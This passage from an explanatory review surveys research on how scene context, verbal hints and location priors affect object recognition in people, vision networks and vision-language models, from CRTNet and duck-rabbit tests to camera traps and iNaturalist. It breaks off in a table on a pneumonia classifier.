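| | Original photograph | Consistent background | Inconsistent background | Object alone |
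|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 56.0% | 18.8% | 5.9% | 10.1% |
| CRTNet | 50.2% | 43.9% | 10.6% | 17.4% |
| CATNet | 37.5% | 29.2% | 3.6% | 6.1% |
| DenseNet | 13.1% | 10.0% | 11.2% | 12.5% |

In the original photographs, CRTNet was right nearly four times as often as DenseNet, and it did almost as well as DenseNet with inconsistent backgrounds. CATNet also gained from the context in the original photographs, but did much worse than DenseNet when the background was inconsistent. CRTNet's design therefore kept most of the benefit of context while losing less accuracy than CATNet on inconsistent backgrounds.

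Misleading backgrounds still greatly reduced CRTNet's accuracy. For objects about four degrees wide, it fell from 76.6% without a background to 51.1% with an inconsistent one. Human accuracy fell from 62.0% to 38.8%.

CRTNet recognised 43.9% of tiny objects on consistent backgrounds and people recognised 18.8%, but this does not mean the network was better at recognising the objects themselves. It recognised only 17.4% of them when they were shown alone, so most of its correct answers must have depended on the background, which came from another photograph of the same kind of object. Pasting also gave the objects unnatural edges and the wrong size for the scene, which lowered people's accuracy much more than CRTNet's.

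### Identifying the background to discount it

CRTNet uses the scene as evidence about the object. *PerceptionCLIP* (An, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) instead identifies the background to stop it from affecting the label. The method works with CLIP and requires no further training.

When CLIP has to choose between the captions "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cow" for a picture of a dog on grass, the grass may match "cow" better, because CLIP learned from many captioned photographs of cows on grass. If both captions end with "on grass", the grass matches both equally well, and the difference between the scores depends more on the animal.

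PerceptionCLIP first uses CLIP to estimate the probability of each background, then classifies the object with each background in the caption, and averages the results:

P(label | image) = sum over backgrounds of P × P(label | image, background)

The calculation can include other properties, such as whether the picture is upside down, blurred or a drawing. An and colleagues call all of these contextual attributes, though blur and orientation are properties of the image more than of the object's surroundings. They also found that it helped to make CLIP's estimates of these properties less confident, because CLIP often gets them wrong. It was right about 74% of the time when deciding whether a picture had undergone a particular change, compared with 50% for guessing.

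On ImageNet, one version of CLIP classified 66.7% of images correctly with the simple caption and 68.0% when the method accounted for the background. Using three attributes raised accuracy to 68.8%, slightly above the 68.3% from a standard set of 80 varied captions. The method produced a larger gain on satellite photographs, where accuracy rose from 54.9% with a caption that mentioned satellites to 59.2%.

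Some of the improvement does not come from context. In a separate test on altered ImageNet pictures, adding a correct description, such as "upside-down", improved accuracy by an average of 1.16 percentage points. A wrong description improved it by 0.57 points, and a string of random characters by 0.64.

The method is more useful when backgrounds are misleading. Waterbirds is a collection of photographs of land birds and water birds in which the background usually matches the bird's habitat. The table shows CLIP's accuracy on the combination of bird and background it classified least accurately, such as water birds on land, for four versions of its image network.

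| Version of CLIP | No background in caption | Land or water | More detailed backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 16.1% | 16.1% | 35.7% |
| ViT-B/32 | 47.3% | 66.1% | 60.3% |
| ViT-B/16 | 26.8% | 16.1% | 41.1% |
| ViT-L/14 | 44.6% | 44.9% | 61.1% |

More detailed descriptions, such as "in a forest", helped every version, but descriptions that only distinguished land from water made one version worse. With the detailed descriptions, average accuracy over all the photographs fell slightly for three versions and by almost nine points for ViT-B/32. Accuracy would also fall on ordinary photographs, because a background that suits the bird is useful evidence and the method discards some of it.

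### Learning context without labels

People learn that toothbrushes belong in bathrooms without being given labels. *Learning to See the Elephant in the Room* (Liu, Sarker and colleagues, 2022) describes SeCo, a network designed to learn such relationships without labels too. An older program first proposes regions that may contain objects by grouping neighbouring areas with similar colour and texture. One encoder then converts a region into a list of numbers, and a separate encoder does the same for its surroundings.

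SeCo also has a memory, a table of several hundred lists of numbers that training adjusts. The network compares the list for the surroundings with every entry in the table and combines the best matches into a prediction of the object's list. Training reduces the difference between the prediction and the actual list. The network could do this most easily by giving every object the same list, so Liu and colleagues added a penalty for lists that vary too little between objects, and another for numbers within a list that repeat the same information.

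Removing the memory lowered accuracy by 12.5%. Its entries seemed to store context rather than appearance, since televisions and potted plants, which look different but both occur in living rooms, used many of the same ones. The system still used labels, because both encoders started from weights trained on ImageNet and the researchers fine-tuned the network before testing it.

The main test was to name an object hidden behind a black patch. To stop people from relying on what they already knew, Liu and colleagues replaced household objects in virtual apartments with unfamiliar shapes called fribbles. One kind of fribble might always appear where a microwave would normally be. People watched 40 short clips, then guessed which fribble was behind the patch in new clips. They learned the associations almost as well when nobody named the fribbles as when somebody did.

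SeCo did better than both groups of people and six other networks that learn without labels. It had not trained on these scenes, but it had used a large collection of ordinary photographs to learn where microwaves and toothbrushes are usually found, whereas people had to use 40 clips to learn where the fribbles belonged. The comparison with the other networks is therefore more informative than the comparison with people.

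In a second test, 437 people clicked where they would put an object, such as a cup, in a photograph. SeCo's predictions were closer to their choices than those of the other networks. Both tests measure only the prior, since the object is hidden or absent. They show that a network can learn a good prior without a label for each object, but they don't show how well it would combine that prior with an image of the object.

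### Separate context modules and large general models

Since 2019, general models trained on very large image collections have become much better at recognising objects, so a special network for context may no longer be worth building. The published comparisons do not settle this, because the developers of CATNet, CRTNet and SeCo compared them with older detectors, classifiers and networks that learn without labels, not with large vision-language models. Doshi and colleagues' 2025 results suggest that models may now need less protection against misleading backgrounds, since those that made the best use of overall shape also depended least on the background.

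The closest recent evidence is about judgements of similarity. In *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment*, Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2026) added a small context module to three large vision networks: DINOv2, SigLIP and a vision transformer trained on labelled photographs. Each network normally converts a picture into the same list of numbers whatever other pictures are present, whereas people's judgements change with context. Given a dog, a canoe and a horse pulling a cart, a person might pick the dog as the odd one out, because the other two are means of transport. With a picture of a deer as context, people picked the canoe.

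Born and colleagues used a collection of judgements in which people saw a picture surrounded by eight others and chose the two most similar to it. From each trial they made sets of three pictures, consisting of the two that the person chose and one that the person did not. The central picture served as the context, and the module had to predict which of the three was the odd one out. It calculates the similarity of pictures i and j in context c as

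s(i, j | c) = xᵢᵀ A_c xⱼ

where xᵢ and xⱼ are the adjusted lists of numbers for the two pictures, and A_c is a table of weights that a single network layer calculates from the context picture. A deer might produce weights that emphasise the features animals share and reduce those that vehicles share. If pictures i and j are the most similar pair, the third is the odd one out. During training, a penalty keeps A_c close to a table that would leave the network's original similarities unchanged, so the context can adjust them but not easily replace them.

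The module improved predictions by up to 15% over a version with the same adjusted lists but no context. It helped all three networks, as well as versions that other researchers had already trained to match people's judgements of similarity. The network trained on labelled photographs gained the most.

This shows that large networks can still gain from a module that models context, at least when they process each picture separately. The version without the module never used the context picture, so the result does not show that such a module beats a general model with access to the same information. The task was to predict which pictures people find similar, and doing that better does not necessarily mean recognizing a blurred loaf better. Born and colleagues propose extending the work to vision-language models that can reason about several pictures at once.

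## People and vision-language models tested on ambiguous and out-of-place objects

A vision-language model receives a whole photograph together with a question in words, so it has access to the surroundings and verbal hints without a special module for context. Researchers have tested how such models use this information when objects are hidden or out of place, or when the picture is ambiguous. Most tests used small, downloadable models with about 1 to 40 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). The "7B" in a model's name means seven billion parameters. Fewer tests included large commercial models, so results from the small ones may not apply to them.

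### Objects in intact and scrambled rooms

Rajaei, Cichy and Soltanian-Zadeh (2026), in *VLMs using language-guided inference capture context-sensitivity of human object recognition behavior*, compared how people and models recognise objects in simulated rooms. Their 2025 preprint, *Does Human-Like Contextual Object Recognition Emerge from Language Supervision and Language-Guided Inference?*, describes leaving some rooms intact and phase-scrambling others. Phase scrambling keeps the amounts of coarse and fine pattern in a picture but shifts the patterns until nothing is recognisable. People recognised objects better in intact rooms, particularly when the object was partly hidden, crowded by other things or seen from an unusual angle. Bayes' rule predicts this, since context should matter most when the image evidence is weak.

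Convolutional networks and vision transformers trained only on images did not benefit from intact rooms as people did. Models trained with language came close to human accuracy, especially those with a vision transformer, such as CLIP. They resembled people most when the researchers queried them through language, without first training them on the task.

Surprisingly, the image-only networks did not benefit, although ImageNet classifiers often depend on backgrounds. The simulated rooms may have looked too different from the networks' training photographs. Language may not be the reason the other models did better, since CLIP learned from about 400 million captioned pictures and many image-only networks learn from about a million photographs.

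A study of partly hidden objects suggests that the amount of training data matters. In *Evaluating model-to-human alignment on image occlusion*, Tousi, Al-Tahan and colleagues (2025) used patterns of circles to hide up to 93% of each ImageNet photograph. Twenty-seven people saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, followed by a mask, and chose one of 16 categories such as "dog" or "car". Of the 24 networks given the same pictures, those trained with text did better than people when the pictures were heavily hidden, and most image-only networks did much worse. But one image-only network trained on more than 100 million images also did better than people.

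The networks' errors only partly resembled people's. Networks trained on both images and text confused dogs with bears and trucks with cars, as people did, but even the best two agreed with people only about half as much as people agreed with each other. Networks trained only on images often answered "clock" or "bottle", objects that share some features with the circles covering the pictures.

### Two-tone pictures and verbal hints

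A Mooney image is a black-and-white picture without greys, texture or many of the original edges. *MooneyMaker* (2026), which introduces software for making these images, explains that people often cannot recognise them at first and have to use prior knowledge. Like a droodle, a Mooney image can make sense after a few words of explanation.

Gopal, Wood and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling the Effects of Language on Visual Perception with Deep Learning*, compared networks with people on Mooney images of objects, using human data from Samaha and colleagues (2018). People named the object freely, named it after a hint about its broad category, or chose from 15 names. For a picture of cheese, 25% named it correctly without help, 60% after the hint "foodstuff", and 95% when choosing from the list. In Morton's logogen model, "foodstuff" would raise the counts for food words, so the picture would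 need to supply less evidence for "cheese".

Gopal and colleagues tested 53 networks trained only on images and 22 versions of CLIP. Networks that were more accurate on ordinary photographs also tended to be more accurate on Mooney images, but they still did worse than people. InstructBLIP, a model that processes a picture and text together, received the same instructions and hints as the people. It was more accurate than people, and its errors on individual pictures agreed with theirs about as well as people's errors agreed with each other.

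This is evidence that a model can use a verbal hint on a degraded picture, but it comes from one model and does not show that InstructBLIP's design was responsible. The researchers got answers from the other networks by training a separate classifier on their image features, so even the CLIP models received no verbal hints.

### The duck-rabbit

Unlike a Mooney image, the duck-rabbit has two valid interpretations. In *Evaluating Vision-Language Models on Bistable Images*, Panagopoulou, Melkin and Callison-Burch (2024) collected 29 such images, including the duck-rabbit and Rubin's vase, whose sides also form the profiles of two faces. They tested 12 models from six families: CLIP, Idefics, LLaVA-1.5, mPLUG-Owl, InstructBLIP and BLIP-2. For each image, they gave the model two labels and calculated which one it assigned a higher probability.

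Most models clearly favoured one label. Changing a picture's brightness or tint hardly affected the choice, except with CLIP and one version of BLIP-2. Rotating the picture affected it more. The wording of the question and labels also mattered. One drawing looks like either a grimacing face or a beggar, and the models' preferences shifted sharply towards the face when the researchers replaced "beggar" with the less common word "panhandler".

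Most models even gave similar answers when the tint was so strong that the picture became a single flat colour. A flat colour contains no evidence for either label, so the models must have had a prior that favoured one. Panagopoulou and colleagues attribute such priors to the models' language part. Versions of BLIP-2 trained on the same captioned pictures but built with different language models had almost opposite preferences for some pictures.

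The researchers also asked three students which interpretation they saw first, and their answers had little in common with the models'. Three people are too few to establish what people normally see. A better comparison used eight versions of Rubin's vase that 70 people had judged in an earlier study by Takashima and colleagues. People tended to see the vase when the faces merged into a continuous background, but the models did not favour "vase" for those versions.

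Takatsuki, Doi and colleagues (2026), in *(How) Do MLLMs Report Bistable Images Like Humans?*, asked whether the things that shift people's answers also shift models' answers. They used the *Harper's Weekly* duck-rabbit and, because models may have memorised facts about such a famous drawing, also generated 50 new pictures. Each looks like a duck's head one way up and a rabbit's head after a quarter turn. They made 100 candidates and kept those that another model, GPT-5-nano, identified as a duck in one position and a rabbit in the other at least four times out of five. They also made unambiguous pictures in the same style, with a duck and a rabbit side by side or only one of them.

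Most of the experiments used five LLaVA models with between 7 and 13 billion parameters, which all process pictures with CLIP's image network. The researchers ran shorter tests on Qwen2-VL-7B, SmolVLM, IDEFICS2-8B and InstructBLIP. They told each model to list every animal in the picture, began its answer with "I see a", and recorded the probability of each possible next word.

With the *Harper's* drawing in its normal position, all five LLaVA models gave "duck" or "bird" a higher probability than "rabbit", and a slight rotation reversed this. Depending on the model, 37 to 44 of the 50 generated pictures had an angle at which the answer reversed, as other researchers had found with people. A red circle near the duck's beak made the LLaVA models more likely to name a duck, and one near the rabbit's mouth made them more likely to name a rabbit. People also tend to look at the beak when they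 see a duck and at the mouth when they see a rabbit. The other four models responded to the circle less consistently.

Verbal hints also shifted the answers. "It starts with 'r'" had a strong effect, and hints about meaning, such as "It's terrestrial", had a weaker one. "It's Easter" raised the probability of a word fragment that is probably the start of "bunny". Brugger and Brugger's Easter result with children went in the same direction, though here the hint may have favoured the word "bunny" as much as the rabbit interpretation.

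The hints had much less effect when the picture was clear. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, first-letter hints raised the probability of the hinted animal to between 23% and 43% on ambiguous pictures, but only to between 3% and 5% on pictures showing only the other animal. When a picture showed only a rabbit, the hint "It starts with 'd'" still made "rabbit" less probable, but it mostly raised the probability of "deer", "dog" and "donkey" rather than "duck". Hints hardly affected SmolVLM.

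Takatsuki and colleagues then altered the internal calculations of LLaVA-1.5-7B to find out how the hints worked. Changes in which parts of the picture the model used to answer explained only about 3% of the hints' effect. The rest came mainly from how the model processed the text. Rotating the picture, by contrast, changed the balance between image patches that represented a bird and those that represented a rabbit. In this model, hints therefore seem to act mostly as a prior and have little effect on how the model analyzes the image.

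The models usually named one animal at a time, although they were instructed to name every animal. On the generated pictures, answers naming more than one animal had only about 10% of the probability, even at the angle where duck and rabbit were equally likely. For a duck and a rabbit side by side, the figure was at least 98%. The LLaVA models also answered that the ambiguous pictures contained one object and the side-by-side pictures two. For a drawing in which a raven and a bear occupy separate regions, three of the five LLaVA models often named both animals and were less certain that there was only one object. Models may therefore name one animal because they represent the duck-rabbit as a single object.

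These results and those of Panagopoulou and colleagues agree more than their conclusions suggest. Both studies found that rotation and wording change the answer, and that models usually favour one interpretation. A model can favour a different interpretation from most people and still shift in the same direction as they do when it gets a hint. However, Takatsuki and colleagues compared their models with published human results, not with people who had seen the new pictures. People also switch between the duck and the rabbit as they keep looking, and the experiments did not test whether models do anything similar. Both studies used small open models, so they are weak evidence about large commercial ones.

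Merlo, Takmaz and colleagues (2025), in *Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)*, cite a study by Junker and Zarrieß in which a scene affected how both people and models described tangrams, ambiguous figures made of a few flat polygons. The effect was larger in people.

### Objects that do not suit the scene

In their own experiments, Merlo and colleagues digitally replaced one object in each photograph of an everyday scene. The new object suited the scene well, moderately or badly. For example, a large piece of ham replaced a laptop on an office desk. As a control, they replaced some objects with others of the same kind. They marked the object's position and asked six open models to name it: KOSMOS-2, Molmo, xGen-MM-Phi3, Qwen2.5-VL and two sizes of LLaVA-OneVision. The largest had about seven billion parameters.

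The models named about 80% of the original objects and a similar share of the same-kind replacements, so the editing had little effect. Accuracy was about 50% for different objects that suited the scene well, and about 40% for those that suited it moderately or badly. Most of the drop therefore came from changing the kind of object, even when the new one belonged in the scene. The original objects were common kinds, and the replacements may simply have been harder for the models to name.

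The researchers also added random visual noise to the object, its surroundings or both. When the surroundings did not suit the object, accuracy rose steadily as noise obscured the surroundings, which is good evidence that an unsuitable scene was a distraction. When moderate noise covered the object, the models still named about half of the original objects and half of the same-kind replacements, but almost none of the different objects, even those that suited the scene. The models could evidently use the scene to guess the most typical object there, but not another plausible one.

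Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2026), in *Contextual Inference from Single Objects in Vision-Language Models*, found that the same change of background can help one model recognise objects and hurt another. They showed LLaVA 1.5-13B and InternVL3.5-14B objects in full photographs and on plain grey, and each model chose the object's name from eight options.

| Model | Object in full scene | Object on grey |
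|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.5-13B | 62% | 71% |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 91% | 76% |

The seven wrong options were typical of other kinds of scene. A model that recognised a kitchen could therefore rule out most of the wrong answers without identifying the object, which may explain some of InternVL's gain. LLaVA did not benefit in this way, although it identified 96% of the scenes correctly.

Both models could also infer a scene from an object alone. With the background removed, LLaVA chose the right scene from eight options 59% of the time and InternVL 53%, against 12.5% by chance. They did better with larger objects and with objects that are common in a scene and rare elsewhere. The same properties predict how well people guess a scene from an object. LLaVA chose the right scene 42% of the time even when it had misnamed the object, so its choice did not depend entirely on the object's name.

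In *ORIC*, Li, Ling and colleagues (2025) asked whether an object was present rather than what it was. They started with 50 photographs and questions that suited the scene, such as whether there was a baseball bat on a baseball field. They then kept each photograph and correct answer but asked about a different object. If the answer was "yes", the new object was unexpected, such as a vehicle beside the field. If it was "no", the new object was plausible but absent, such as a sheep in a country scene that contained only a cow.

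GPT-5 answered all the ordinary questions correctly and about 60% of the new ones. Janus-Pro-7B, InternVL3-9B and Qwen3-VL-8B scored 96% to 98% on the ordinary questions and 56% to 60% on the new ones, where guessing would score 50%. In other examples, GPT-5 missed a train in an office and reported a ball on a baseball field where there was none.

For the full test, Li and colleagues made 2,000 such questions from 1,000 photographs and tested 18 models. On a score from 0 to 100 that penalises both missed and invented objects, Qwen3-VL-8B reached 79.6 and GPT-5 78.6, and most of the others were between 60 and 77. Llama-3.2-11B-Vision scored 33 because it answered "no" to every question. The correct answer was "yes" for half of the questions, but GPT-5 answered "yes" to only 42%, so it missed unexpected objects more often than it reported absent ones.

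These results show that scenes strongly affect the models' answers, but not that the models are worse at detecting unexpected objects. Suppose a model's sensitivity (d′) is 1 in every scene. When an object suits the scene, the model answers "yes" 84% of the time if the object is present and 50% if it is absent. When an object does not suit the scene, it answers "yes" 50% of the time if the object is present and 16% if it is absent. The model would be right on 84% of the ordinary questions, where the present objects suit the scene and the absent ones do not. It would be right on only 50% of the new questions, where the absent objects suit the scene and the present ones do not.

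The selection of questions may also have lowered the scores. For the "yes" questions, Li and colleagues used only the smaller half of the objects in each photograph, and small objects are harder to see. From these, they chose the ones GPT-5 had judged unlikely when given only the names of the other objects, which probably put GPT-5 at a disadvantage. Still, a model needs to get these questions right if it is used where unexpected objects matter. When Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B further on 600 similar questions, its scores improved on this test and on two other tests of whether models describe pictures correctly.

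### Memorised knowledge against the image

An object can also act as context for its own parts. Somebody who recognises a chicken expects two legs before looking at them. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) tested how strongly models depend on such expectations. They added a third leg to birds, a fifth leg to mammals and a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo, and changed flags, chessboards and optical illusions. They tested five leading commercial models of the time: Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, o4-mini, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7.

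All five models correctly identified the unaltered subjects and counted their parts. On the altered pictures, they were right 17% of the time on average, and about 76% of their answers would have been right for the normal version. They counted the legs correctly for 1% of the three-legged birds. The cause resembles shortcut learning, since "two legs" is right for almost every picture of a bird in a model's training data.

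Removing the background raised accuracy by 21 percentage points, and writing the subject's name on the picture lowered it by between 2 and 6 points. Neighbouring objects also misled the models. When the number of dots in each cell of a grid followed a pattern and one cell broke it, models often gave the number the pattern predicted. With longer reasoning, accuracy rose to about 40% on some of the questions, but it was lower when the reasoning was longest.

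*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) addressed the possibility that the models were simply bad at counting by using mostly small numbers and testing people too. It used 554 pairs of pictures, each with one normal picture and one showing an unusual number of parts, such as a rabbit with four ears. The study tested 14 open models and two commercial ones, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, with step-by-step reasoning turned off. Accuracy averaged 91.6% on the normal pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones, and in 77% of the errors on altered pictures, the model gave the usual number. Models that were merely bad at counting would have given a wider spread of wrong numbers.

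People chose the right number for 97.5% of the altered pictures. The researchers used the majority answer of 25 people who saw each picture for a few seconds, so a typical individual probably did somewhat worse, but this could hardly explain a 48-point gap. Both commercial models did worse on the altered pictures than the best open models, Gemma-4-31B (64.6%) and Qwen3.8-27B (62.1%).

Sun, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing What Is Actually There*, found similar drops in accuracy for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 on a wider range of pictures. Their questions first drew attention to what is normally true, which made the test harder. The table lists accuracy in the three studies, but the scores are not comparable between studies because the pictures and questions differed.

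| Study | Who or what answered | Normal pictures | Altered pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vo and colleagues | Five commercial models, average | 100% | 17% |
| Alzahrani and colleagues | People, majority answer | 98.9% | 97.5% |
| Alzahrani and colleagues | 16 models, average | 91.6% | 49.5% |
| Alzahrani and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9% | 47.5% |
| Sun and colleagues | GPT-5 | 78.3% | 46.7% |
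| Sun and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.7% | 46.6% |

Alzahrani and colleagues then tried several ways to reduce the errors. Replacing the subject's name in the question with a general word, such as "animal" for "parrot", made almost no difference, so the picture itself must have triggered the expectation. Blurring everything except the parts to be counted improved accuracy by 4.3 points. Warning that some images were digitally altered also improved the models' accuracy by 4.3 points but barely affected people. Turning on step-by-step reasoning in four open models added 3.8 points. Models were especially likely to give the usual number when a part was missing, which they did for about two thirds of those pictures.

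Sun and colleagues gave the models cropped, enlarged views of the part in question. This helped GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 but had little effect on several open models or made them worse.

Vankadaru and DuTell (2026), in *Believing Is Seeing*, tested whether the choice between expectation and image follows a rule like Bayes'. They gave models an unfinished statement and a picture that contradicted its likely ending. One picture, for example, showed a pirate with an eagle on his shoulder where a model would expect a parrot. They used only cases in which the model gave the expected answer when it had no picture. They then blurred the pictures or added noise, and fitted this equation to each of 11 open models:

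logit P(answer follows the image) = a log τ − b π + c

Here τ is the clarity of the image, π is how strongly the model favours the expected answer without a picture, and a, b and c are constants fitted to the model's answers. With the clear pictures, the models followed the image between 64% and 82% of the time. In ten of the 11 models, clarity made this more likely and a strong expectation made it less likely. In the other, Gemma-3-12B, the effect of expectation was uncertain. The two effects added together, with little sign that one changed the other, much as context and image evidence add together in Morton's model.

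Bayes' rule would give the logarithm of the prior odds a weight of 1, but the estimated weight, b, was only between 0.09 and 0.24. Other differences between the pictures probably explain part of the shortfall, because the weight was larger in the three models where the researchers strengthened or weakened the expectation for the same picture. Clarity and expectation together explained only 3% to 10% of the variation in the answers, so the equation describes a tendency but predicts single answers poorly.

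Turning the object that contradicted the expectation grey reduced the models' preference for the image's answer, while greying an equal area elsewhere had almost no effect. However, cropping the picture to the object made seven of nine open models less likely to follow the image. This seems to conflict with Vo and colleagues' finding that removing backgrounds helped, but the expectation in Vankadaru and DuTell's test came from the unfinished statement. Cropping therefore did not remove the expectation, and it may have removed information that helped to identify the object.

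Vankadaru and DuTell also tested three newer commercial models, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. Like the open models, these gave the answer that matched the image more often when the image was clear. They did so 83% to 91% of the time with a crop around the object, and 30% to 51% of the time with a crop of the same size from a random part of the picture. Their answers therefore depended heavily on whether the unexpected object was visible.

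## Context in practical use: wildlife cameras, medical images and fingerprints

Laboratory experiments on context usually change one thing at a time. When a program moves to a new nature reserve or hospital, the backgrounds and equipment can change, and so can how often each thing it has to recognise appears, all at once. Field studies can show how much relying on context harms performance in practice, but they seldom show how much each change contributed.

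### Wildlife cameras in new places

Biologists monitor animals with camera traps, fixed cameras that take pictures when they detect heat or movement. Pictures from one site have much the same background, and each site has its own mix of species. If one camera mostly photographs bobcats, a network can learn to treat the rocks and bushes at that site as evidence for a bobcat, and this shortcut fails at other sites.

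Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) measured this in *Recognition in Terra Incognita* with 57,868 pictures from 20 sites in the American Southwest. They trained a convolutional network to distinguish 15 kinds of animal at ten of the sites, then tested it on pictures from the same sites on other days and from nine new sites. One version received whole pictures and another received only the area inside a box around the animal.

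| Network's input | Errors at known sites | Errors at new sites |
|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 19.1% | 41.0% |
| Box around the animal | 8.1% | 19.6% |

With either input, the network made more than twice as many errors at new sites as at known ones. All the sites were in one region and the overall mix of species was similar in the two tests, so unfamiliar species do not explain the difference. Removing most of the background halved the errors at new sites, though part of that gain probably came from enlarging the animal. The gap between known and new sites remained, so the background cannot be its only cause. A site's lighting, camera angle and equipment also affect how the animal itself looks. For example, some of the cameras used infrared light and others a white flash.

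More training pictures from the same sites barely helped. At new sites, the network that received boxes was right 80.6% of the time when trained on a quarter of the pictures, 83.0% with half and 83.4% with all of them.

Animal detection transferred to new sites better than species identification did. A detector scored about 77 out of 100 at known sites and 71 at new ones. Beery, Morris and Yang (2019), in *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review*, proposed using one general animal detector everywhere and training a species classifier on a small set of labelled pictures from each new region. They had seen accuracy collapse in some new regions, and attributed this to changed backgrounds and to species missing from the classifier's training data. New sites are still a concern, and *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (2026) describes tests of species models on three image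 collections that were not used to train them.

### Other pictures from the same camera

A fixed camera also supplies useful context. Animals often follow the same trail day after day, and a biologist who cannot identify a blurred animal will look at the pictures taken just before and after it. *Context R-CNN* (Beery, Wu and colleagues, 2019) presents a detector that uses other pictures in a similar way.

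For each region of a picture that might contain an object, the detector computes a list of numbers. It also has a memory of up to 8,500 such lists from the same camera's other pictures, covering as much as a month, with the date, time and position of each object. The detector compares the region with everything in the memory and combines the best matches:

weights = softmax(k(A) · q(B) / (T√d))

addition = f(weights · v(B))

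A is the region's list, B is the set of stored lists, d is their length, and T controls how strongly the weights favour the best matches. Training sets the values inside the layers k, q, v and f. The detector adds the result to A before it labels the region, so clear pictures of warthogs on a trail can help it recognise a half-hidden one. The stored pictures need no labels, so the method can work at a new site.

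The table gives results for Serengeti pictures taken at sites absent from the training set. The score, mean average precision, runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a model finds and correctly names more of the objects with fewer false alarms.

| What the detector could use | Score |
|---|---|
| Each region separately | 37.9 |
| All regions in the picture | 44.9 |
| The picture and the two next to it | 46.4 |
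| A month of pictures | 55.6 |

Other regions of the same picture helped because animals often appear in groups. Using both the neighbouring pictures and the month-long memory raised the score slightly further, to 55.9. The full system raised the score from 56.8 to 76.3 on camera-trap pictures from the American Southwest, and from 38.1 to 42.6 on pictures from traffic cameras.

The memory also includes pictures without animals, which let the detector learn that a rock it might otherwise keep mistaking for an animal never moves. The researchers examined the system's 100 most confident detections in pictures labelled empty and found that 97 were animals the human labellers had missed. The other three were all the same tree, which the system had labelled a giraffe. Once such a mistake is in the memory, it can reinforce the same mistake in later pictures, although many pictures of one tree are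 hardly better evidence for a giraffe than a single picture.

Both networks used information about the site. The 2018 classifier learned what its training sites looked like, which was no longer relevant after the move. Context R-CNN learned to look up information about whichever site it was working at. But the two studies used different tasks and scores, so they do not show how much of the 2018 loss a memory would recover.

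### Place and date as a prior

Some species look almost identical but live in different places, like the European toad and the spiny toad. Mac Aodha, Cole and Perona (2019), in *Presence-Only Geographical Priors for Fine-Grained Image Classification*, used two separate networks to identify such species, one for the photograph and one for the place and date:

P(species | image, place, date) ∝ P(species | image) × P(species | place, date)

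The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The formula follows from Bayes' rule if the image and the location are independent given the species, and if every species is equally common overall. Neither assumption is exactly true. The researchers acknowledge that a photograph's background can contain information about where it was taken.

The second network learns from records of sightings, which show where people found a species but not where they looked and failed to find it. It therefore treats a species as probably absent from places with no record of it. During training it also accounts for who made each record, because the lack of a beetle record means little if the photographer only reports birds.

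The researchers tested the method on photographs of 8,142 species from iNaturalist, a website and app where people post wildlife and help each other identify it. The prior raised accuracy from 60.2% to 72.7% on one set of photographs and from 50.2% to 58.4% on another. Leaving out the date lowered accuracy by only 0.3 points on the first set, so nearly all the benefit came from the location. The prior still added about 11 points to a better image classifier. On 100 everyday categories such as "band" and "iPod", it added only half a point, because most of these things are not confined to particular places.

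A badly estimated prior can make a classifier less accurate. In *Spatial Implicit Neural Representations for Global-Scale Species Mapping*, Cole, Van Horn and colleagues (2023) trained range models on 35.5 million sightings of 47,375 species. Their best model raised an image classifier's accuracy by 6.8 percentage points, but a much simpler type of model lowered it by 0.6 to 5.6 points.

iNaturalist introduced a range model of this kind, the "geomodel", in 2023. In its announcement, iNaturalist reported that the top suggestion was right 75% of the time from the image alone, 83% with a prior based on counts of nearby sightings, and 87% with the geomodel. By default, the site also hides species that the geomodel does not expect nearby, and this removes the correct species about 6% of the time. Weighting is safer than hiding, because a clear enough photograph can outweigh a low prior but not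 a prior of zero.

Keeping the prior separate also lets people see where it disagrees with an identification. iNaturalist asked a dragonfly expert to check the 223 records, out of 2.1 million, that were most surprising for their location. The expert found that 197 were misidentified. The other 26 were not, and one of them extended the known range of the slaty skimmer. A system that always followed the prior would have rejected those 26 records along with the errors.

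The prior can also become circular. In a comment on the announcement, one user wrote that nobody can reliably distinguish California's three species of tree frog by appearance, yet nearly all identifications on the site match a published range map. If people identify the frogs from the map, and the geomodel learns from their identifications, its predictions will match the map whether or not the map is right.

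Later versions of the combined system were more accurate on average, at 90.7% according to iNaturalist's *New Computer Vision Model (v2.16) with over 1,000 new species!* (2024). But accuracy varied by region. *New Computer Vision Model (v2.12) with 1,983 new taxa* reports that an earlier version's accuracy was as low as the 60s in Africa. iNaturalist (2026) was still using both models in May 2026, when it announced an update to them.

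Location is less useful for identifying an animal when many candidates share it. *Spotted* (2026) describes a system that identifies individual hyenas and leopards from their markings. With location and time alone, it picked the right animal 48% of the time among 102 leopards, 25% among 109 hyenas and 8% among 415 hyenas. Combining location with the image gave the best results. Hyenas may be harder to tell apart by location because they live in clans that share a territory.

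*Scout* (2026) describes a system that uses a camera site's location to help identify animals but suppresses cues from the background. A vision-language model narrows the candidates to species likely to live at that location, and the system trains a classifier on pictures of those species pasted onto empty pictures from the site's own camera. Because all the species appear against the same backgrounds, the rocks and bushes should give the classifier little information about which animal is present.

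### A pneumonia classifier that could recognise the hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained a convolutional network on chest X-rays from two American hospital systems, Mount Sinai and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of X-rays had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% at the NIH. They also tested the network on X-rays from Indiana University, where 1.0% had the label.

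The performance measure was AUC, the probability that the network gives a higher score to a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia than to a randomly chosen one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

| Test X-rays | AUC |
|---|---|
| Mount Sinai and NIH together | 0.931 |
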